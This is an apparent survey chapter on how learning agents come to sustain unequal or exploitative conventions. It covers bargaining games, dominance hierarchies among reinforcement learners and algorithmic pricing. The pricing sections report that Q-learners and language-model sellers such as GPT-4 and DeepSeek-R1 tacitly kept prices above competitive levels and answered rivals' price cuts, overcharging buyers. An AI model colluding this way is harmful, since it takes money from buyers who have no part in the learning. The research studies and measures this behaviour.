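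The usual model is the Nash demand game, in which two players each ask for a share of 100. If their requests add up to 100 or less, each gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, allowed only three requests, which give a player these payoffs:

| | Partner asks for 30 | Partner asks for 50 | Partner asks for 70 |
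|---|---|---|---|
| **Player asks for 30** | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Player asks for 50** | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| **Player asks for 70** | 70 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agents belong to two groups, dark and light, and whenever members of different groups meet, the dark agent asks for 70 and the light agent for 30. A light agent who asks for more gets nothing, and a dark agent who asks for less gets less, so the convention is a strict equilibrium between the groups. It keeps light agents at their security level, since asking for 30 always yields 30. The reverse convention and the one in which both sides ask for 50 are also strict equilibria.

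Without labels, agents can't tell which of them should ask for 70, so only the even split can serve as a convention for everyone. An unlabelled population can still get stuck in a mixture where 4/7 of its members ask for 70 and the rest ask for 30. Both requests then earn an average of 30, while asking for 50 earns only 21. The mixture is wasteful because in about a third of meetings both agents ask for 70 and get nothing.

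### How a meaningless label comes to matter

In Axtell and colleagues' simulations, each agent remembers what its last $m$ partners asked for. It assumes that its next partner will make each request as often as those partners did, and it chooses the request with the highest expected payoff. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it picks a request at random instead. In the version with labels, agents also remember whether each partner was dark or light, and they work out a separate reply for each label. The label is unrelated to ability, payoffs or memory.

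The simulations had 50 agents of each kind, with $m = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and agents played about once per period. From one random starting state, the population was close to equal sharing after 150 periods, both within and between groups. From another starting state, agents shared equally within each group after 225 periods, but dark agents asked light agents for 70 and light agents gave way. In a third run, the dark agents dominated in the same way and shared equally among themselves, but the light agents could not settle on a convention with each other.

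These conventions arise by chance and persist because agents remember past encounters. Once more than 40% of the dark partners that a light agent remembers have asked for 70, asking for 30 earns it more than asking for 50. Dark agents then learn from its lower requests that asking for 70 works well for them. Axtell and colleagues stress that every agent in the resulting class system gives its best reply to its own experience.

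The fair convention has the advantage in the long run. Axtell and colleagues state that it is the only stochastically stable one when random choices are rare, memories are long and the population is large relative to memory length. This follows from the payoffs. The unequal convention breaks down most easily when light agents ask for 50 by mistake. A dark agent does better by also asking for 50 once more than 2/7 of the light partners it remembers have done so. The fair convention breaks down most easily when one group asks for 70 by mistake, but these demands have to fill more than 2/5 of a partner's memory. Both accidents are rare, but the second is much rarer when memories are long.

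Axtell and colleagues measured how long unlabelled populations took to reach equal sharing when they started in the wasteful mixture of high and low requests. With only 10 agents, a memory of 13 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it took more than 100,000 periods on average, and the time grew exponentially with both memory and population size. They did not measure how long the class system lasts, because it almost never broke down, even in small populations where the wasteful mixture would have ended after a few thousand periods. Their claim that unfair conventions eventually give way therefore depends on a mathematical limit that their simulations with labels did not reach.

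Light agents could in principle speed up change by deliberately asking for 50, but each attempt means giving up the 30 they would otherwise have received. With 50 light agents, one agent's requests make up only about 2% of what dark agents remember about the group, so an agent that does this alone bears the whole loss and has almost no effect.

### Does the inequality emerge, or only persist?

Weisbuch (2018), in *Persistence of discrimination*, kept the game and the labels but changed how agents learn. Each agent keeps a score $J$ for each of the three requests instead of remembering what its partners asked for. After each game, it shrinks every score by a small fraction $\gamma$ and adds its payoff to the score of the request it made. It chooses each request with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta J}$, so a large $\beta$ makes it stick closely to the request with the highest score.

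The 70–30 convention is a resting state in this model, whereas in the original it was only a very long-lived phase. But Weisbuch found that populations reached it only if their initial scores already leaned towards inequality, and never from unbiased random scores. He concludes that learning can strengthen and preserve discrimination that began in some other way, such as through war or invasion, but does not create it.

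Weisbuch's simulations are weak evidence that the 70–30 split can last, because his agents almost stop experimenting once they settle on a demand. With the settings he used to map the model's states ($\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 0.05$, and payoffs as fractions of 1), an agent that has settled on asking for 30 tries something else about once in 80,000 games. Populations can therefore stay in a state where everyone asks for 30 and leaves 40 unclaimed, although any agent that asked for 70 would get it. A learning rule that preserves such an obvious mistake would preserve almost any habit. The 70–30 split is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that either agent would get less if it alone changed its demand, and this is better evidence that the split can last.

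Weisbuch's negative result also depends on his learning rule. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, used Axtell and colleagues' rule without the random errors and started agents with no memories, so they chose their first requests at random. Her populations still reached unequal conventions, for example when the possible requests were 45, 50 and 55. Whether inequality can emerge from a neutral start therefore varies between reasonable models of learning, but once established it can last in all of these models.

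### Why the smaller group can end up worse off

In Axtell and colleagues' simulations, the two groups were the same size, and either could end up with the larger share. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, made one group smaller. He applied replicator dynamics to each group, counting payoffs from meetings within and between groups, and used requests equivalent to 40, 50 and 60 out of 100. With groups of equal size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in equal sharing between the groups, and the rest were divided evenly between the two unequal conventions. When the minority made up 1% of the population, it got the smaller share in about 62% of simulations and the larger share in less than 7%.

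Bruner attributes this to the groups adapting to each other at different speeds. Almost everyone a minority member meets belongs to the majority, so its success depends on adapting to the majority's behaviour. Majority members rarely meet the minority and have little reason to adapt to it. The minority therefore settles on a reply to the majority's initial behaviour, and the majority later learns to exploit that reply. This is a cultural version of the Red King effect between hosts and symbionts, with group size taking the place of evolutionary speed.

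Learning faster hurts the minority only if its early reply is cautious. The table shows what a minority member would earn on average from each of the three requests if the majority initially made them equally often. It also shows which group had the advantage in O'Connor's simulations as the majority grew.

| Possible requests | Asking low earns | Asking for 50 earns | Asking high earns | Group favoured |
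|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 50, 80 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 26.7 | Minority, slightly |
| 30, 50, 70 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 23.3 | Majority |
| 40, 50, 60 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 20.0 | Majority |
| 45, 50, 55 | 45.0 | 33.3 | 18.3 | Majority |

The advantage switches from one group to the other at the point where asking low begins to earn more than asking high. In the 30–50–70 game, asking for 50 is the best early reply, so the majority's advantage is modest. When O'Connor simulated this game with 18 majority members and 2 minority members, the majority got the larger share in only about 20% of runs. This rose to about 85% as she made agents more likely to open with a high request when they had never met anyone from the other group. Existing discriminatory norms had a similar effect, because the minority adapted to them faster than the majority abandoned them.

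Bruner found no minority disadvantage when the same proportion of each group switched to its best reply at every step. O'Connor's agents also use best replies, but a minority member's memories of the majority fill up faster than a majority member's memories of the minority. The two results are consistent because the minority disadvantage comes from unequal rates of adjustment.

Agents must also read the labels reliably. Bruner found that when the minority made up 25% of the population, its disadvantage persisted only if agents identified their partner's group correctly more than 95% of the time. With more errors, equal sharing became overwhelmingly likely. Having agents meet members of their own group more often did not change which convention emerged, but it reduced the number of unequal encounters the minority faced.

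In other games the minority can come out ahead. In the battle of the sexes, Bruner found that a group making up 5% of the population got its preferred meeting place in over 64% of simulations. *Red Queen and Red King Effects in Cultural Agent-Based Modeling* (2022) reports that in hawk-dove games, majorities have the advantage when losses from conflict are large and minorities have it when they are small. O'Connor also found a small minority advantage when agents could choose among nine requests, but it reversed when the agents were risk-averse. Bruner claims that group size alone can disadvantage a minority, not that it explains most real cases.

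Where a minority does lose, its losses are much easier to see than the majority's gains because they are larger per member. Suppose the minority is a tenth of the population and partners meet at random to divide 100. Members of the same group share equally, but in mixed pairs the majority member gets 70. Minority members then average 32 per meeting, 18 less than under equal sharing, while majority members average 52, only 2 more.

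### Unequal wages for equal candidates

Unlike the demand game, which ends after one pair of requests, wage negotiations allow counteroffers, and either side can look elsewhere. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) models a hiring market with these features. Firms and equally productive candidates meet at random and bargain over the gain from employment. Both sides are equally likely to make the first offer. Each rejection shrinks the gain by a discount factor, after which either side can return to the market at a cost.

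Their main theorem shows that candidates can receive different wages in a subgame perfect equilibrium, where no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point, even after an unexpected offer. For example, if the discount factor is 0.9, the parameter for returning to the market is 0.1, and firms are equally likely to meet either of two types of candidate, one type can get 90% of the gain and the other 6%. Candidates of the second type accept because everyone expects them to get less if they hold out, and the equilibrium relies only on threats that agents would really carry out.

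This theorem shows that unequal wages can persist once the agents have the right strategies, but it does not model learning. Equal wages are possible under the same conditions, and the two types of candidate differ only in the strategies they use.

Kamp and Fish study learning in a much simpler game, with one proposer, one responder, a fixed number of rounds and no outside market. Their algorithm, Follow the Regularized Leader, repeatedly chooses the strategy that would have done best so far, with a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. They prove that one version of it has no regret in the long run if the opponent also chooses from a limited grid of offers.

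They then prove that two learners using another version converge to a Nash equilibrium in the one-round game. The responder ends up with the smallest of the proposer's first offer, the responder's own first acceptance threshold and its reference threshold.

For the two-round game, the convergence proof covers only certain starting points. With offers in steps of 1/16, a firm that initially offers half can end up giving a candidate either 1/16 or 15/16, depending on the candidate's initial strategy. In the paper's simulations of this game, every tested pair of starting strategies converged, usually to an unequal split.

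Kamp and Fish show that two learners of equal merit can settle on very unequal terms because they began with different bargaining positions. They do not prove that a no-regret learner will reach an unequal outcome, because their no-regret result and their convergence results require different penalties and learning rates. They also do not prove that learners in the full hiring market would find the unequal wages of the main theorem.

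### Ranks among reinforcement learners

Labels can also identify individuals instead of groups. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained populations of six agents in a game they call Chicken Coop. In each episode, the agents form random pairs and play a single round of Chicken. An agent that plays hawk against a dove earns 5 and the dove earns −2. Two doves earn 0 each and two hawks earn −10 each. An agent sees only its opponent's identity number, so earlier rounds can affect its behavior only through training.

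Each agent had its own neural network and learned with PPO, the same standard algorithm that Garcia Segura and colleagues used for their language models. The agents received no reward for rank or for following a norm.

Rachum and colleagues adapted their measure of dominance from research on animals. An agent's aggressiveness towards an opponent is the share of their games in which it plays hawk. The absolute difference between two agents' aggressiveness towards each other is their rapport:

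$$\mathfrak{R}_{ij} = |g_i - g_j|.$$

If the rapport exceeds 0.55, the more aggressive agent counts as dominant. A pair that took turns would have a rapport of zero, so the measure distinguishes dominance from fair alternation. But two agents that constantly fought would also score zero, so a low rapport does not show that a pair gets along. The measure also uses only the agents' moves, so the payoffs are needed to determine who gains.

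In the four sample populations that Rachum and colleagues examined in detail, every pair developed a dominance relationship. Which agents dominated varied from run to run, and 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies. Of these, only 17 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If the pairs had settled their relationships independently by chance, about 2% of the possible patterns would have been free of cycles. Cycles may be rare because each agent uses one network for all its opponents, so success with hawk against one opponent may make it more aggressive towards others.

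Rachum and colleagues then made agents misidentify their opponents some of the time. Dominance relationships became weaker as agents identified their opponents less accurately. This supports Bruner's finding that unequal conventions need readable labels, although Bruner's agents, unlike these, could adopt a fair convention instead.

The ordinary payoffs keep the ranks in place. If a subordinate plays hawk against a dominant agent, its payoff drops from −2 to −10. The dominant agent loses even more, dropping from 5 to −10, but it keeps playing hawk because its opponent usually yields. Backing down would give it a higher payoff only if the subordinate played hawk more than 5/13 (about 38%) of the time. A subordinate that tries hawk occasionally therefore learns that challenging lowers its payoff long before its opponent learns to yield.

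Newcomers also tended to take on the ranks of the agents they replaced. Rachum and colleagues put some trained agents in a population with untrained newcomers, gave each newcomer the identity number of the agent it replaced, and then trained the newcomers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, a median of 80% of the relationships among the newcomers matched those among the agents they had replaced, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The newcomers had never met those agents, so they must have learned their ranks from how the experienced agents treated their identity numbers. An agent can therefore inherit a low rank through its label alone.

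In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, the ranks were less stable, and agents settled into one for a while before moving to another. Rachum and colleagues also found similarities between the agents' hierarchies and those of hens and mice. For the mouse comparison, however, they chose the learning rate that made the resemblance greatest, so that match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

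Garcia Segura and colleagues later reproduced part of this result with pairs of naive language models, which also split into a winner and a loser in Chicken. Their experiments involved only two agents at a time, so they did not test whether groups form and enforce ranks or whether newcomers learn them. Rachum and colleagues used a single learning algorithm and recommend trying others, including opponent shaping, which an agent might use to try to raise its rank.

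### When order is worth its price

Rachum and colleagues think hierarchies are useful because they stop conflicts from escalating, and would like designers to use hierarchies to coordinate artificial agents. The payoffs in Chicken Coop partly support this. In a clean ranking of six agents, an agent's average payoff per game depends on how many others it dominates.

| Opponents dominated | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
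|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 5.0 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.0 |

If the agents could not recognise each other, each would play hawk 5/13 of the time in the symmetric equilibrium and earn −0.77 on average. The hierarchy leaves five of the six agents better off than this and only the lowest worse off. But taking turns would avoid conflict just as well and give every agent 1.5. Compared with taking turns, the hierarchy benefits the top three agents and harms the bottom three.

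The case for inequality is weaker in the demand game, because equal sharing is a strict equilibrium and, like the 70–30 convention, wastes nothing. A light agent that gets 30 from every dark agent is no worse off than in the wasteful unlabelled mixture, where everyone averages 30. But once a population can reach equal sharing, the 70–30 convention only moves 20 from the light agent to the dark one.

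Unequal treatment is not always exploitation. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) defines discrimination as different treatment of apparently equal agents based only on their visible identity. In one model it surveys, by Pęski and Szentes, agents refuse profitable partnerships with the other group because they expect their own group to shun them afterwards. That convention is discriminatory, but both groups lose the partnerships and neither necessarily gains from the other's loss. The 70–30 convention is exploitation in the sense used here, because dark agents get more than an even split at the expense of light agents in the same position.

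The dominant agent in a Chicken Coop pair also exploits its subordinate, earning 5 where taking turns would have given it 1.5. An agent in the middle of the ranking exploits some partners and is exploited by others, so exploitation is a property of each relationship rather than of an agent. Better learning would not help the subordinates. The agents could not have taken turns, because they saw only each other's identity numbers. A shared signal for whose turn it is, or a memory of who yielded last time, would at least make taking turns possible.

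## Pricing algorithms that learn to overcharge buyers

When sellers' pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high, buyers pay more but take no part in the learning. In Chicken and the demand game, by contrast, the agents that lost out were learners and could try something else. Because the pricing algorithms all do well, comparing their payoffs with one another would not reveal that buyers are being overcharged.

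### The repeated pricing game

Economists usually model this as repeated Bertrand competition. In each period, sellers set their prices simultaneously and buyers then decide what to buy. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical and cost 1 to make. For every 100 potential buyers, seller 1 sells

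$$q_1 = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$. The 1 in the denominator accounts for people who buy nothing.

The competitive price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly price, 1.92, gives the sellers the highest joint profit. If they could choose only between these two prices, the formula implies that a seller would earn:

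| | Other seller charges 1.92 | Other seller charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1.92** | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| **Seller charges 1.47** | 36.8 | 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means overcharging. If both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their joint profit rises by about 23 and buyers lose about 39. Buyers lose more than the sellers gain because some stop buying, which reduces total sales from 94 to 73. An even split between sellers and buyers has no obvious meaning, so the competitive price serves as the baseline for exploitation here.

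Calvano and colleagues measure how far profits lie between the two reference points:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}.$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi_N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi_M$ the profit at the monopoly price. $\Delta$ is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly pricing.

A high price is an equilibrium of the repeated game only if no seller gains by cutting it, once the other's response is taken into account. Against a seller that charges 1.92, the most profitable price is 1.66, which earns 41.1 for one period instead of 33.8. Suppose the other seller responds by charging the competitive price forever, and each seller values next period's profit at $\delta$ times this period's. The cut then doesn't pay if

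$$\delta \ge \frac{41.1 - 33.8}{41.1 - 22.3} \approx 0.39.$$

Milder punishments can also deter price cuts if the sellers are patient enough. The high price is an artefact if a seller could gain by cutting its price, even after the other seller responds, but its algorithm hasn't learned to do so. An artefact can last a long time, but a seller with a better algorithm would end it by cutting its price.

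### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues' sellers were Q-learners. Each kept a table of the long-run profit it expected from every price, given the prices both sellers charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, the table had 3,375 entries. After charging price $a$ in situation $s$, earning $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, a seller updated one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

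The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the weight given to new experience. Sellers began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to whichever price had the highest entry. They could not communicate and had no instructions to keep prices high.

The average $\Delta$ ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings. It was 85% for the combination that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely.

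They then tested what kept prices up by forcing one seller, after both had settled, to cut its price for a single period to the level that maximised its immediate profit. Both sellers then followed their learned strategies. The other seller cut its price in the next period, and in most cases the two gradually returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and lowered the first seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average.

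The response to a price cut looks like punishment. When both sellers had settled at a price of 1.78 and the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other lowered its own to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. After small cuts, both sellers went below the imposed price, which would be surprising if prices were simply drifting back to a resting point. The punishment was always temporary. A seller that punished forever would have been stuck at low prices as soon as the other experimented.

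When punishment could not deter price cuts, prices were close to competitive. Sellers with no memory of past prices earned only modest extra profits. When $\delta$ was 0.35, too low for even permanent punishment to sustain the monopoly price, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points.

More competition reduced the overcharging without removing it. $\Delta$ was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. It was below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random, and fewer than a tenth of those sessions ended in equilibrium.

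### Learned punishment or failed learning

High prices alone are poor evidence that sellers are punishing price cuts. In an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, Q-learners restricted output and so raised prices. The effect was even larger when the learners were short-sighted and had no memory, although such sellers cannot sustain high prices by punishing cuts.

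Other researchers doubt that Calvano and colleagues' sellers learn to collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), which proposes auditing sellers for regret, summarises three objections. Den Boer and colleagues examined the same algorithm and concluded that the simulations do not provide enough evidence that it systematically learns collusive strategies. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration can produce seemingly collusive outcomes. Banchio and Mantegazza attribute such outcomes to statistical links between the learning algorithms.

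Calvano and colleagues' own checks address part of this criticism. They calculated the best response to each seller's final strategy. In 50.5% of sessions at their main settings, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they reached. Across all these sessions, sellers lost an average of only 0.2% of their profits by not playing a best response. So in this experiment, the strategies that produced the high prices were at or close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

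This doesn't show that the equilibrium would survive continued learning, because the sellers settled only once they had almost stopped experimenting. Calvano and colleagues counted a session as settled when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The learned strategies also depended heavily on the partner each seller had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners and turned off random exploration, $\Delta$ dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

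Slow learning limits the practical relevance of these results. At the midpoint of the tested settings, sellers needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes. However, profits began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their algorithms in simulation first. The test with new partners suggests that this training would speed up later learning but would not produce high prices immediately.

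### High prices without threats

Sellers can also keep prices high when neither is able to threaten the other. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) ran every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms for 10 million periods. The products were identical, so all buyers went to the cheaper seller. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended near the competitive price, which in this market is close to cost. Q-learning was not among the seven, so these results do not contradict those of Calvano and colleagues.

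The clearest exception was a pair of sellers using UCB, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate of its payoff. Their prices ended up 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. UCB learns only from its own profits, so neither seller was watching for price cuts and punishing them. Either seller could have earned more by changing its price, and the potential gain was larger than in any other pairing. The high price is therefore an artefact, though it was still there after 10 million periods. A plausible explanation is that two copies of UCB try prices in step, so neither learns how much it would gain by undercutting the other.

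Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two no-swap-regret sellers in this market end up with a profit margin of at most one step on the price grid. Two sellers with only ordinary no-regret guarantees, however, can keep prices high.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs an example in which one seller uses a mean-based rule and the other steers the first into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. The construction builds on Deng and colleagues' work on exploiting such learners, but here both sellers have vanishing ordinary regret and both profit. They earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no player could gain by systematically replacing one action with another.

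Two no-swap-regret sellers would end up in a correlated equilibrium and earn less. The owner of the steered algorithm therefore has little reason to want both sellers to adopt more careful learning rules, even though buyers pay more under the current ones.

### Language models as sellers

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with competitors or punishing them.

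Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the priority, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices and profits above the competitive level. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first prompt and averaged 28.6 per seller with the second, a $\Delta$ of about 55%. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits hardly changed this.

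The agents' notes help explain the high prices. When Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its next price was 0.039 higher on average. With a sentence about undercutting instead, it was 0.038 lower. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but this alone cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The evidence that agents punished price cuts is weaker. With the first prompt, a price cut of 0.10 by one agent predicted a cut of about 0.01 by the other in the next period. Because agents also tended to stay near their own recent prices, the response would add up to about 0.02 over time. According to the demand formula, a seller that cut the monopoly price by 0.10 for one period would gain about 4.3 and lose about 1.0 from this response. A large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger reaction than these averages from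 ordinary play suggest. If it didn't, the agents would be keeping prices high to avoid a price war that would cost them less than they expect.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. $\Delta$ was 43% for the average profit and 60% for the median profit. More capable models can therefore still overcharge, though GPT-5.2's profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's with the same prompt.

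High prices are less robust when the sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the agents' patience, information and number.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Unequal access to data on past prices | 7% |
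| Large and small versions of the model | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The effects of differences in patience and information fit the theory, because a short-sighted seller gains more from cutting its price and a poorly informed one cannot reliably punish a rival's cut. Differences in model size had little effect on the final price, though the larger model tended to set the high price and the smaller one followed. The markup was highest with three sellers, so adding sellers did not steadily lower it.

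Bichler and colleagues also reproduced the high prices with language models, including in the market with identical products, but only when they deployed the models in certain ways. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices kept prices high. Agents that received summaries and updated a probability distribution over prices every 25 or 50 periods moved towards the competitive price.

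Further tests in a market with differentiated products suggest that the information a seller receives matters more than the form of its output. Hiding the other seller's prices and replacing the full history with a summary had the largest individual effects. Having sellers choose a distribution over prices instead of a single price made little difference. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

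A capable competitor can undo the high prices. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model that tried to keep prices high with a learner that used its rival's prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. The learner priced slightly below the language model and took 71% of the total profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped trying to keep prices high, and both prices fell to about 19% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. The high price was not an equilibrium between these two sellers, because a seller could earn more by undercutting it.

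Sellers can coordinate on more than price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models divided up the market in a game where firms chose how much of several goods to produce.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

Assad and colleagues provided the best-known field evidence by studying petrol stations in Germany, some of which switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. They compared markets by how many local competitors had switched. Hartline, Long and Zhang report that prices rose substantially in two-station markets after both stations switched. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins increased only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing.

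This pattern counts against the simplest harmless explanation, that the software just helps a station price better, because then a station that switched alone should also have earned more. But the stations chose whether to switch, and those choices may have been related to other changes in their local markets, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment.

The study also cannot show why prices rose. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and higher margins are not evidence of how a station would have responded to an unexpected price cut. Learned punishment would require both stations to use responsive algorithms, but so would the mechanisms that don't involve threats. The petrol data are therefore compatible with either a stable equilibrium like the one Calvano and colleagues found or an artefact like the one UCB produced.

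## Selection among language-model agents

The language models that set prices adapted during a run by reading past prices and their own notes. A population of agents can also change when people replace some of its members. Users switch to assistants that work well for others, developers reuse successful prompts, and companies withdraw agents that perform badly. None of this requires changing a model's parameters.

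Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that a population of language-model agents meets the three standard conditions for evolution. Behaviour varies because agents use different models and prompts. It passes from older models to newer ones, or from one agent to another through text. Users and developers favour the agents that do their tasks best.

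In an experiment on this process, 12 agents play a Donor Game. Each agent starts with 10 units, and in each round a donor decides how much to give its partner, which receives twice that amount. No two agents meet more than once, so a generous donor can gain only if later partners take its record into account. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents stay, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

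Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which earned more than those of GPT-4o. Earnings also differed between runs with the same model, depending on the strategies the first agents happened to write.

Cooperation in such a game can decay even while every agent is cooperating. Suppose all agents refuse to help known free riders. An agent that helps everyone does equally well as long as there are no free riders, so indiscriminate helpers can become common by chance, which gives free riders someone to exploit. The Claude populations developed increasingly complex ways of punishing free riders, while the GPT-4o populations became less trusting.

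### Aggressive and cooperative strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether selection favours aggressive instructions. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the standard prisoner's dilemma, 25 each for aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. They then turned the strategies into programs and simulated populations of 12 agents, each with one attitude. For each 1,000-round match, an agent drew a random strategy from those written for its attitude.

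At each step, the simulation copied one agent, favouring those with higher payoffs, and replaced a randomly chosen agent with the copy. The run ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude. If attitude had no effect on payoffs, the chance of all 12 becoming aggressive would equal the initial share of aggressive agents.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and 500 runs per condition instead of 100. The table gives selected results from both studies. Each payoff is the average per round for the attitude named first. A "refined" strategy is one the model criticised and then rewrote, and a "scenario" prompt disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation.

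| Model and prompt | Aggressive against aggressive | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against cooperative | Aggressive takeovers, starting from 4 of 12 | Aggressive takeovers, starting from 8 of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, standard | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 3.00 | 14% | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, standard | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.42 | 2.99 | 4% | 36% |
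| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, refined | 2.43 | 2.77 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scenario | 1.29 | 0.99 | 1.80 | 2.57 | 24% | 65% |

When the three attitudes started out equally common, aggression took over in at most 27% of runs for each of Zúñiga Bolívar's 12 combinations of model and prompt, less than the one-third expected by chance.

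Aggression can hold its own once it is common. With ChatGPT-4o's standard prompt it is an ESS, because aggressive agents earn 1.81 from each other and a cooperative newcomer earns only 1.55 from them. In a large population with just these two attitudes, aggression spreads when its share exceeds

$$\frac{3.00-2.09}{(3.00-2.09)+(1.81-1.55)} \approx 0.78.$$

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the threshold is 91%, so aggression has a much smaller basin of attraction. In the 12-agent ChatGPT-4o population that began with eight aggressive agents, agents with each of the three attitudes initially earned about 1.94, so selection favoured none of the attitudes at first. This fits the 66% of runs that ended in aggression, which is close to the two-thirds of agents that were aggressive at the start.

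These simulations could not end with aggressive agents exploiting cooperative ones, because every run continued until only one attitude was left. The payoffs also rule out a stable mixture of the two. In all 18 combinations of model and prompt in the two studies, when programs made no mistakes, aggressive agents earned less from cooperative agents than cooperative agents earned from each other. A few aggressive agents would therefore die out in a large cooperative population.

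Extort-2 could coexist with unconditional cooperators because it scored 3.5 against them. The cooperative strategies the models wrote are harder to exploit, since most resemble tit-for-tat and retaliate. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive agents outscored their cooperative partners by 2.09 to 1.55, but each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

Refining the strategies made aggressive agents more competitive. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, refinement raised their takeover rate from 12% to 59% when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive. However, the refined aggressive agents also cooperated with each other much more, earning 2.43 instead of 1.00, so counting takeovers alone overstates the harm. They often took over even though cooperative agents earned more against every kind of opponent. In a population of 12, chance can easily outweigh a modest difference in payoffs.

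Random mistakes had a similar effect. When each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggression took over more often from an equal start in all 12 of Zúñiga Bolívar's combinations. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes deliberate aggression harder to recognise. But they also found that noise tended to narrow the payoff gaps between attitudes, which gives chance more influence on the outcome. When eight agents started out aggressive, only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly exceeded the 67% expected by chance, reaching 77% and 73% with two of its prompts.

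Zúñiga Bolívar found that outcomes varied more with the model's provider than with its generation. This does not show that a provider's safety training caused the difference, because each provider's model also turned its own strategies into code, and Google's two models differed considerably. Every run reused the same 25 strategies per attitude, so the 500 runs measure the role of chance in selection, but not how much the results would change if a model wrote new strategies.

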